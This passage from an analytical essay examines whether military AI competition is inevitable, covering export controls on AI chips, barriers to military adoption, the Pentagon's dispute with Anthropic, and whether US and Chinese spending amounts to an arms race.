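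The US government has since changed its policy several times. As Gupta and Reddie recount, in January 2025 the department announced a worldwide system that would give trusted allies easy access to chips, deny them to countries of concern, and set quotas for everyone else. Within four months it said it would withdraw the system. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed sales of H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie blame this instability on the government's failure to define the weaponization it wanted to prevent, which left commercial interest as the only standard for judging a change.

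EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that by May 2026 officials had approved licences to export more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, though the records carry the note "Approved, not shipped". According to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of the export-control bureau had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

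A company that cannot import restricted chips may still be able to use them in somebody else's data centre abroad. On 16 November 2026 the bureau issued a rule against this (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must now investigate whether anyone in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, owns or controls their customers. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need new licences, because the commerce secretary considers chips sold there unusually likely to be sent on to other countries. A few days later the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that no further limits on older Nvidia chips for China were needed (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

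China's own proposal mainly concerns know-how. On 16 October 2026 two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of exports that are banned or need permission. The draft would ban the export of AI agents that serve national defence and of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-linked newspaper. The rules would also cover companies that want to install models containing restricted technology on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use such models through an online programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports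 that one of the ministries presents the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country.

China's list is still a draft, so any evidence that controls slow military use has to come from the American ones, and that evidence is thin. China seems to be short of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The controls are plausibly part of the reason, but a comparison of two data centres cannot show how large a part, or whether any Chinese weapon arrived later than it otherwise would have.

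There is also evidence that developers can work around a shortage. Gupta and Reddie note that Chinese firms trained Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, both among the best models of their time, on chips that complied with the export rules. The controls probably have most effect on military software that needs a data centre, such as large language models for planning or for finding flaws in enemy networks, and even there they may only delay it. They can do little about target recognition on a drone, because a government would have to restrict the kind of small computer that also runs warehouse robots and traffic cameras.

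## Whether a national lead in AI becomes a military lead

Premise 2 is that a national effort to lead in AI yields military AI. Many politicians believe the stronger claim that the country with the best AI will also have the best armed forces. Horowitz opens *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* with Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), people in Washington who want to beat China to superhuman AI expect American military dominance to disappear if China gets decisively ahead.

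The case for inevitability requires only that countries can turn AI into weapons, and a country can do that while trailing in AI, as Ukraine does. Governments use the stronger claim, that a national lead in AI becomes a military lead, to justify hurrying. If that claim is false, a country that slowed down would give up less than its leaders fear.

### Programmes that aim at the transfer

Between July 2025 and June 2026, the American government tried three times to push its armed forces to use more AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 deals mostly with the civilian economy, but it also states that the country "must aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" to stay militarily pre-eminent (quoted in Steckler, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, 2026). A month later, senior Pentagon officials moved the department's main AI office from the top leadership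 down into the research division. They said this would help, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025) warned that it could put the president's plan at risk.

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for an "AI-first" force. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes the strategy's central premise as "the side that learns and fields the fastest wins". Hegseth also said that moving too slowly had become riskier than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

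President Trump then signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June, directing every national security agency to adopt AI faster. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) lists the memorandum's four pillars as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the Pentagon had until September to update its directive on autonomous weapons. A critic writing in War on the Rocks described the approach as "adopt now, build the necessary systems later", because the Pentagon had not hired the evaluators and lawyers needed to match the faster adoption. Lackey, who discloses that his company sells planning software to the military, complains that the emergency budget request later that month contained no dedicated money for AI software.

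If armed forces absorbed civilian AI automatically, the American government would hardly have needed three such orders in eleven months.

China's equivalent is military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in the mid-2010s so that the armed forces and the civilian economy would share technology, staff and facilities. Some Americans conclude that the Chinese state can simply command its companies. A contributor to The Cipher Brief writes that China "can put its tech sector to work for its military tomorrow", whereas the United States has to pass a bill first.

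Procurement records suggest that the Chinese military gets much of its civilian AI by buying it, as the Pentagon does. In 2025 researchers at CSET published a study of more than 2,800 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military had announced in 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms companies and research institutes remained important suppliers, but most of the organisations that won more than one contract were firms that reported no state ownership. Civilian universities won contracts too. These awards are good evidence that civilian AI reaches the Chinese military. However, a contract notice shows only that the military ordered a system, and the system may never have worked or reached a unit.

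Allies pool their efforts to develop military AI. NATO runs DIANA, an accelerator for start-ups whose products have both civilian and military uses, and more than twenty of its members back a venture fund of about €1 billion. In 2025 NATO also bought a version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir. The first part of AUKUS covers submarines, and the second covers advanced technology, including AI and autonomy. In a 2023 trial in Britain, its three members flew drones together, exchanged AI models and retrained them in flight.

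These schemes spread military AI to countries that could not build a leading model. This supports the weak form of premise 2 but counts somewhat against the strong form, since an ally can use Maven without having a company like Palantir of its own.

### Fast technology and slow armies

Horowitz explains why the best technology and the best army can end up in different countries. In his adoption-capacity theory, how fast a military innovation spreads depends on its financial cost and the organisational change it requires. The financial cost depends on the price of the equipment and on whether it comes from commercial or purely military technology. Organisationally, an innovation is hard to adopt if it disrupts what a force regards as its main job or threatens the status of its elite, such as the fighter pilots in an air force.

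Horowitz gives the example of the aircraft carrier, which the Royal Navy invented in 1918. The British led the world in battleships, so at first they imagined that carriers would launch planes to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as floating airfields and changed naval warfare. He warns that the United States could repeat the British mistake with AI, because it is hard to argue for painful reforms in a force that believes it is already ahead.

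He left open how long a lead in the technology itself would last. If military AI grows out of commercial products, rivals can buy or imitate it, and the first country to have it gains little. If the important uses come from secret military research, or need more computing power than most countries can afford, the leaders keep their advantage longer.

Both patterns have since appeared. A Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for drones at $300 each, which almost any army can afford. American experts estimate that China's most advanced models are six months or less behind America's, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. Even that lead can be eroded by "distilling" American models, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. The White House has accused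 groups based mainly in China of doing this in large campaigns, as Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reports.

A six-month lead is short compared with the time an army needs to change. Suppose country A gets a new model six months before country B, but A's army takes five years to learn to use it well and B's takes four. B's army will have the capability six months before A's. The Cipher Brief's contributor makes the same point about a three-month gap.

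In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compare AI with electricity. They argue that a general-purpose technology changes armies broadly but after a long delay, and partly by making the whole economy more productive. For example, electric motors are not weapons, but they help an army when factories use them to produce more shells. Ding and Dafoe expect the largest gains to go to armies that can draw on a strong industrial base in the new technology.

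They think a national advantage matters, but that it depends on how widely a country's industry uses the technology. A country could train the best model every year and still lose this advantage to one whose factories, shipyards and engineers made more use of slightly worse models. Their theory also changes the timetable for premise 2. If AI resembles electricity, a large part of its military effect will come long after the current contest between laboratories ends.

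### Eight barriers in the American military

Steckler's study, which the Carnegie Endowment published in August 2026, is the most detailed recent account of what slows an army down. Steckler, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI and a former US Army aviation officer, used autonomous drones as his case. He drew on his own service, published records and interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, the defence industry and universities, and sorted the obstacles into eight groups.

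| Barrier | What it means | Steckler's example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The machine cannot yet do the job | The best object-detection models do about 30 percent worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory |
| Cultural inertia | People resist new ways of fighting | Army aviators treated drones as accessories to helicopters |
| Bureaucratic processes | Rules and divided responsibilities slow purchases | A programme meant to deliver thousands of drones delivered hundreds |
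| Political obstacles | Legislators, firms or voters object | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone |
| Industrial challenges | Factories cannot make enough | One manufacturer puts the cost of American-built drones at 100 times that of foreign ones |
| Testing and evaluation | Proving that a system works takes time | An unmanned helicopter first flew in 2013 and won clearance for operations in 2019 |
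| Integration | Units have to learn and trust the system | A warship captain fighting the Houthis in 2024 put off an AI software update |
| Oversight | People must approve the use of force | Pilots waited five minutes for clearance to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s |

Steckler saw the cultural problem himself. From 2014 the Army paired Apache helicopters with the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle, and the helicopter crews were too busy to manage it. Some units began deploying without their Shadows. The Army nevertheless named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion in 2021, partly for persisting with the pairing, and did not end the scheme until 2025. He concludes that the military resists new methods but refuses to drop them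 once it has adopted them.

Bureaucracy hampered the Replicator Initiative, which the Biden administration launched in 2023 with a promise of thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Only a few hundred drones arrived. Most were Switchblades, which had struggled against Russian jamming and cost about $100,000 each, compared with less than $1,000 for most expendable drones in Ukraine. Replicator had no budget line, so it had to use the armed services' money and existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and separate offices managed the drone and its munition.

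Everyday office work shows a similar lag. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an American official said that 20 minutes with a commercial AI model at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents or connect the military's AI platform to an email inbox. However, a different official told the New York Times that the Pentagon had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. These accounts suggest that the armed forces can obtain a new model quickly and still be slow to use it well.

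Steckler thinks a total war against a power such as China would reduce most of the barriers. Ukraine, for example, cut the time it takes to test and approve unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. But a war would not quickly produce substitutes for Chinese motors and batteries, or change a whole army's training and doctrine. Steckler would keep two of the barriers, testing and human oversight, but modernise them, because soldiers will not use machines they distrust. In May 2025, however, the Pentagon cut the staff of its central testing office by nearly 74 percent.

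The study is a limited test of premise 2. Interviews and examples can show that the barriers exist, but not how many years each one adds to adoption. Steckler chose autonomous drones partly because they are among the hardest cases, and he accepts that software is easier to build and spread. He also studied only one army in depth. The United States loses its lead through slow adoption only if China adopts faster, and Chinese officers presumably also have career incentives and favourite weapons that slow adoption.

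Nothing in the list makes AI weapons impossible either. In summer 2025 the Pentagon gave a small firm, SpektreWorks, a $30 million contract for a cheap attack drone called LUCAS, and American forces were flying it in combat less than a year later. SpektreWorks had copied the design from Iran's Shahed. In a recent Pentagon drone competition, a Ukrainian producer and its British partner scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. In both cases the United States, which has the leading AI laboratories, took its drone design from a country that has none, whose designers had learned more from experience of war than they could have from a lead in AI.

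### AI in the war with Iran

The United States began its campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026 with a large advantage in AI, and used it. Steckler cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets American forces could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's Claude to Maven raised the number to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

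That comes to about 340 targets a day, well below what the software could handle. The comparison is rough, since processing a target is different from hitting it, and the heaviest strikes came at the start. But it suggests that something other than the speed of analysis limited the bombing for most of the campaign. It could have been the supply of aircraft and munitions, or the number of targets worth hitting.

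Steckler finds that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes, but that this "has neither led to strategic success nor changed" how America fights. He compares the war with Vietnam, where American commanders also counted sorties and bombs and still did not win. The software helped the armed forces do more of what they already did well. Scharre (2026) argues from the same war that cheap drones and AI are narrowing the gap between the United States and its adversaries, because smaller states and armed groups can now afford them.

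Steckler's finding undermines the idea that a lead in AI reliably brings victory, although it is a judgement about only one campaign. A supporter of military AI could fairly object to judging the technology by this war, since no targeting system can make up for the wrong aims and the United States might have done worse without Maven. Nobody can rerun the campaign without the software to find out.

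The war is strong evidence for the weaker claim. Within a few years, models that companies had developed for civilian customers were being used in attacks to recommend targets. Faster targeting also puts more pressure on the people who are supposed to check the targets. An airstrike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 175 children and teachers, and the American military opened a formal investigation. Steckler mentions the strike when discussing human oversight but does not attribute it to AI.

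### Anthropic's refusal

Premise 2 rests on the assumption that a government can use the AI its country's companies make. In 2026 Anthropic refused part of what the Pentagon wanted, which tested that assumption.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations by January 2026. The terms had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the military used the model.

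In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", wording close to what Hegseth would soon require in every AI contract. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Hegseth replied that Raytheon does not tell the military how to use the missiles it makes. In his view, elected governments, not company executives, should decide how to fight.

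On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February.

The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that officials later narrowed the contractor ban to work on defence contracts. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that a group of former officials and policy experts, including former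 CIA director Michael Hayden, called the use of the "supply chain risk" label against an American firm "a category error". They said Congress had meant the label for companies beholden to foreign adversaries.

Claude was harder to remove than to ban. The Pentagon set a 180-day deadline in early March, then restarted the 180 days on 2 April, which moved the deadline to 29 September. Contractors passed the order on to their own suppliers, as the arms maker General Atomics did in April in *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026). Software firms build on each other's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it uses relies on Claude.

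On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. The New York Times reported that many of the largest military contractors received a similar Air Force letter in mid-July, with the same final deadline and a warning that their Pentagon business was at risk. Within a month the Air Force told the contractors to "stand by" and said they did not have to remove anything for now. A Pentagon official called the new guidance temporary and said the order to remove Anthropic's products was absolute.

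The government had more success with its own systems. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of advanced AI suppliers approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. By September about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, including all of the work on Maven, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the department's AI. He said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael is not a neutral source, but he also admitted that the Pentagon had made a mistake in relying on one model.

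The courts split. On 27 August the district court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though it agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company under a different law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchases (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The judges ruled two to one that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

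Anthropic kept its own limits, though doing so hurt the company. But the Pentagon replaced Claude within months, so the refusal did not stop the American military from using large language models in Maven, its targeting software. Anthropic had not tried to stop that use. It objected to machines that kill without human oversight, and Maven at that point recommended targets for people to approve.

A firm's power to refuse seems to depend on whether the customer can buy from another firm. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that his company and most of the field shared Anthropic's red lines. Yet OpenAI and Google DeepMind both signed Pentagon contracts without the safeguards Anthropic had demanded, and some of their employees resigned over it. If all the leading laboratories had insisted on the same two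 limits, the Pentagon would have had a much harder choice. The companies were in the same position as the two states that would each hold back only if the other did.

The Pentagon made an exception for itself where it had no good substitute. Two months after the break, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The National Security Agency (NSA) received permission to use it "experimentally", both to test American military networks and to look for weaknesses in foreign ones. A former senior official said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament". Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) reported that Trump's June memorandum allows a waiver for Mythos. Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations before the break, so the exception was a bigger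 concession for the government than for the company.

The dispute could also make other firms less willing to refuse. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about disagreeing publicly with the Pentagon. But Anthropic's consumer app gained downloads after the ban, so a company with enough civilian customers may be able to afford to lose a military one.

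### A discovery that needed no weapons programme

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies informed the American government first, and did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

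Three days earlier the NSA had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after an American briefing, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use. But the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance, according to the Financial Times.

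Cryptography keeps military orders and diplomatic messages secret, and it lets a computer check that a software update comes from its maker. A government that can break it may be able to read an enemy's messages or forge them. In this case, two companies came across a possible way to do this while testing general models. The discovery, like a model that can find software flaws, is only a potential weapon until someone builds it into an attack, and there is no public sign that anyone has.

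This is the best case for premise 2 in its strong form, because almost none of Steckler's barriers apply to using such a discovery. A small team of codebreakers at an intelligence agency can work from a mathematical result without manufacturing anything, retraining an army or persuading helicopter pilots to change their habits. In this field, a lead of a few months in AI could give a country a real advantage over its rivals, at least until they change their cryptography. The same is probably true of the software flaws that Mythos finds.

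The companies could choose what to do with the discovery, and they chose to give defenders time. However, secrecy may not last. If two laboratories found weaknesses independently, a third may do so too, possibly in a country whose government would rather exploit them than announce them. Switching to the newer standards protects future messages, but not messages that an intelligence service has already intercepted and stored.

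## Whether military AI competition is an arms race

Premise 3 is that rivals react to each other's advances. Many people go further and say that states are in an AI arms race. Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief acquisition officer, warned in 2020 of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". This stronger claim would help the case for inevitability, because in an arms race every purchase by one side gives the other a strong reason for the next. Two states that react only mildly to each other may just buy a few more drones each year.

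### What makes a build-up a race

In a 1958 essay, the political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalitions, resulting from conflicting aims or mutual fear. Colin Gray, a scholar of strategy, offered a broader definition in 1971, in which adversaries rapidly increase or improve their weapons and reorganise their forces with each other's behaviour in mind. The word "improve" matters for AI because better software can make drones more dangerous without increasing their number.

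Neither definition includes a threshold for what counts as fast. Michael Wallace proposed one in a 1979 article, which *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* uses as its standard. He regarded growth in military spending of 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation, as normal. In an arms race, he wrote, it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25. A budget doubles in about 16 years if it grows by 4.5 percent a year, about seven years at 10 percent, and about three at 25 percent.

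Wallace added that both states in an arms race must be building up at the same time, have roughly comparable capabilities, and have foreign and defence policies that depend heavily on each other. The buildup must also result from their rivalry rather than from unrelated domestic forces. The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War is the standard example. In 1909 Britain decided to build eight battleships, though some ministers had wanted only four, because it feared that Germany was secretly building faster.

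### Scharre's case against the label

Scharre argued in 2021 that military AI competition does not meet Wallace's definition of an arms race. AI is not a weapon, and a state can race to adopt it across the economy, as states once raced to industrialise, without racing to arm. Scharre accepted that the United States and China might well meet the conditions about comparable capabilities and interdependent policies, but objected that military spending on AI was too small. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon's 2020 budget of more than $700 billion included $5 billion for AI-related research and development, or roughly 0.7 percent. Private investment in AI was much larger, but most of it did not go into weapons, so including it would weaken the case for speaking of an arms race.

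Scharre preferred to call the competition a security dilemma, but did not conclude that it was harmless. Scharre also allowed a looser sense of "arms race", borrowed from biology, in which predators and prey can keep evolving to outdo each other without either gaining an advantage. Armies might push each other towards ever faster and more automated decisions in the same way.

A small share of total spending cannot by itself rule out an arms race in AI weapons. Wallace's threshold is a rate of growth, but 0.7 percent is a share of a budget, and a programme with a tiny share can still double every year. The Anglo-German race was also mainly about one class of weapon, not total military spending. Fast growth alone does not establish a race either, since an army that raises its AI budget from $1 million to $3 million has tripled it without starting one. A convincing case would need fast growth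 from a substantial base in two states at once.

### The 240-fold increase

At first sight, the Pentagon's 2027 budget request shows this kind of growth. In April 2026 the department asked for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops drones and other uncrewed systems and has taken over the Replicator Initiative. The group received $225.9 million for 2026. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* puts the increase at 24,070 percent.

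Most of this increase comes from a change in bookkeeping. The 2026 figure was one small office's budget, while the 2027 figure covers programmes across the armed forces. A Pentagon official told the military news site Task & Purpose that it includes "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, training and maintenance. A fairer starting point is the $13.4 billion the department requested for autonomous systems in 2026, the first year it counted them as a category. According to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*, $9.4 billion of that was for aircraft and $1.2 billion for software and networking technologies.

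Even this comparison needs correcting, because the new request includes things other than drones and, despite what the official said, leaves some drones out. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks the request down into $16.9 billion for buying uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them, $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack, $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy" and $4.3 billion for staff and institutions. The Congressional Research Service lists separate requests for uncrewed aircraft and vessels, such as a refuelling drone for aircraft carriers, that total about $6.8 billion.

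| What the comparison covers | 2026 | 2027 request | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's whole budget | $225.9 million | $54.6 billion | 242-fold |
| All autonomy in 2026 against the group's whole budget | $13.4 billion | $54.6 billion | 4.1-fold |
| All autonomy in 2026 against uncrewed systems and collaborative autonomy, with the separate drone programmes added | $13.4 billion | $28.2 billion | 2.1-fold |
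| The group's money in the regular budget only | $225.9 million | $1 billion | 4.4-fold |

The third row probably compares the most similar categories, although they still don't match exactly. A doubling in one year is far above Wallace's threshold. But the Pentagon would have up to five years to spend the group's money, and officials described it as a one-time increase. Spread evenly over five years, the part outside the regular budget comes to less than $11 billion a year.

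The department also asked for $29.5 billion for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal". Together the two requests come to about $84 billion, or 5.8 percent of the Pentagon's total request of $1.45 trillion. That is eight times the share Scharre cited for 2020, though the older estimate covered only research and development, and the newer figure includes jammers and supply vehicles as well as AI. If Congress had approved the full $84 billion, Scharre's argument from small budgets would be out of date.

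### What Congress has enacted

The Pentagon put only $1 billion of this $84.1 billion in its regular budget request, all of it for the Autonomous Warfare Group. The other $83.1 billion was in a separate $350 billion package that the Pentagon hoped Congress would pass by reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority.

The package has very little chance of passing. House Republicans offered only $60 billion for defence in July, and the Senate did not vote on any version before the November midterm elections (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*). Democrats won those elections and take control of Congress in January. On 12 November Trump urged Republican senators to act immediately, but a week later Santaliz (2026), in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*, reported that many of them did not want to spend their last weeks in power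 adding to the national debt.

Congress has not passed the regular defence budget either. The armed forces were running on a stopgap law set to expire on 11 December 2026. On 8 December, House leaders released a bill to extend it to 19 March 2027 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026). The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) lists full-year funding for military construction and veterans in the same bill, but not for weapons.

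The committees have shown how much they might accept. Three backed only the $1 billion for the Autonomous Warfare Group. In a later draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* adds $3 billion, on the grounds that regular budgets should pay for more of this work. If that comes on top of the first billion, the group would get about 0.4 percent of the defence bill, far more than it had in 2026 but far less than the sum in the headlines.

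Wallace meant his test to apply to military spending as a whole. The full request would have raised the Pentagon's budget by 44 percent in a year, more than four times his threshold. The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) provides $1.072 trillion, and the Senate committee's draft nearly $1.1 trillion, against the $1.01 trillion that Congress enacted for 2026. These totals do not cover exactly the same items, but they suggest growth of roughly 6 to 9 percent before inflation. That is below Wallace's threshold, and some of the increase would replace munitions that American forces used up in the war with Iran. Growth could also stop, since the likely next chair of the House Armed Services Committee has talked of a $1 trillion cap, according to *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026).

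So the United States fails the spending test, judging by the money Congress is likely to approve. But the test may be a poor one for this kind of weapon. In December 2025 the US Army announced a $1 billion programme to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, at roughly $2,900 each. It expected deliveries to rise from tens of thousands in 2026 to hundreds of thousands by 2027. The programme costs about a thousandth of one year's defence budget, so an army could multiply its drones many times over without visibly raising total spending. These drones don't necessarily carry AI, but the same would be true of drones that did.

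A military can also fund autonomous weapons by cutting other weapons. The Pentagon's Emil Michael said in June that if budget reconciliation failed, the department would consider how many "exquisite" weapons to sacrifice for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). A force that did this would change quickly on a flat budget. Wallace would not count that as an arms race, but Gray might.

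### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Gray's definition includes the reorganisation of forces, and the Pentagon is planning a large one. In June 2026, senators proposed a command for robotic warfare under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters and have some of the powers of a separate armed service. He called the planning effort Project Agincourt.

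Under an internal memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach its first level of readiness by 1 October (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. According to the memo, Hegseth could "delegate available authorities as necessary" without new legislation, so a weaker version might go ahead anyway. But the money to start it was supposed to come from the same reconciliation package (Myers, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, 2026).

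The command is better evidence of a lasting commitment than a budget request. A one-time payment runs out, but a headquarters with a four-star general will request money every year and give officers a career in robotics. It would also avoid the divided control that hampered Replicator. Whether it is evidence of an arms race depends on why the Pentagon wants it, and Hegseth's announcement does not settle that. An army can learn the lesson of Agincourt, that cheap weapons can beat expensive ones, without a particular rival in mind.

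### What is known about China

An arms race needs at least two participants, and the evidence about China is much weaker. China announces its total defence budget but publishes nothing like the American lists of individual programmes. The announced budget grew by 7.2 percent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation, which is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold. Actual spending is probably higher. In its 2024 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon estimated that China spends 40 to 90 percent more than it announces. If the hidden spending is a steady share of the total, it doesn't change the growth rate, but if it is growing faster than the announced budget, China could be over the threshold without outsiders being able to show it.

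China now spends more on military equipment than the United States, according to a report that CBS News covered in December 2026. If that is right, it undermines the common assumption that America outspends every rival, and it makes the two powers more comparable in Wallace's sense. But this comparison of spending levels does not show how fast either side's spending is growing. It also does not show how much China spends on AI, because military equipment includes ships, missiles and trucks.

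Price differences also affect these comparisons. Chinese shipyards pay welders less than American ones do, so a sum in yuan buys more shipbuilding than its dollar equivalent at the market exchange rate. Economists can use price surveys to correct for this when they compare food or rent, but for weapons the correction involves a good deal of guesswork because nobody publishes the price of a Chinese guided missile.

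The best-known estimate of spending on military AI is old. CSET examined several hundred contracts from 2020 and concluded that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment. The American estimate for that year, $5 billion, was of the same order, but it covered research rather than equipment contracts. CSET's later study of contract awards shows that the buying has continued, but it counts awards rather than money spent and omits secret contracts.

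Nobody outside the Chinese government can say whether Chinese spending on military AI is growing by 5 percent or 50 percent a year. Better access to documents would solve only part of the problem. When a Chinese company improves a vision model for delivery robots and the army later buys it, nobody can say how much of the research was military. The same is true of research at Google or OpenAI. In 2021, Scharre made this point about American spending, and it applies even more now that armed forces use the same language models as everyone else.

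### Reaction, parallel modernisation and domestic causes

Even if both countries' spending on military AI turned out to be growing very fast, this would not show that each was reacting to the other. If two neighbours install solar panels in the same year, one may be copying the other, or both may have noticed that panels had become cheap.

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson gave a simple way to separate these causes in his mathematical work on arms races between the world wars. If x is the amount of arms that state A has, and y is the amount that state B has, then:

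rate of change of x = ky − ax + g

The first term is A's reaction to B, and k measures its strength. The second, −ax, is the restraining effect of cost, which grows with A's stockpile. The third, g, stands for everything that would make A arm even if B had no weapons. Richardson mostly had grievances in mind, but g could also include other enemies, a domestic arms industry or a new technology. B has an equation of the same form. If both states react strongly enough to outweigh the cost, their arms grow without limit. Otherwise, they settle at some level.

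An arms race in Wallace's sense requires k to be large on both sides. In parallel modernisation, k is near zero and g rises in both countries together, perhaps because both have gained access to the same chips and models. Spending could look identical on a graph in the two cases, but if one state changes course for reasons of its own, the other follows only in an arms race.

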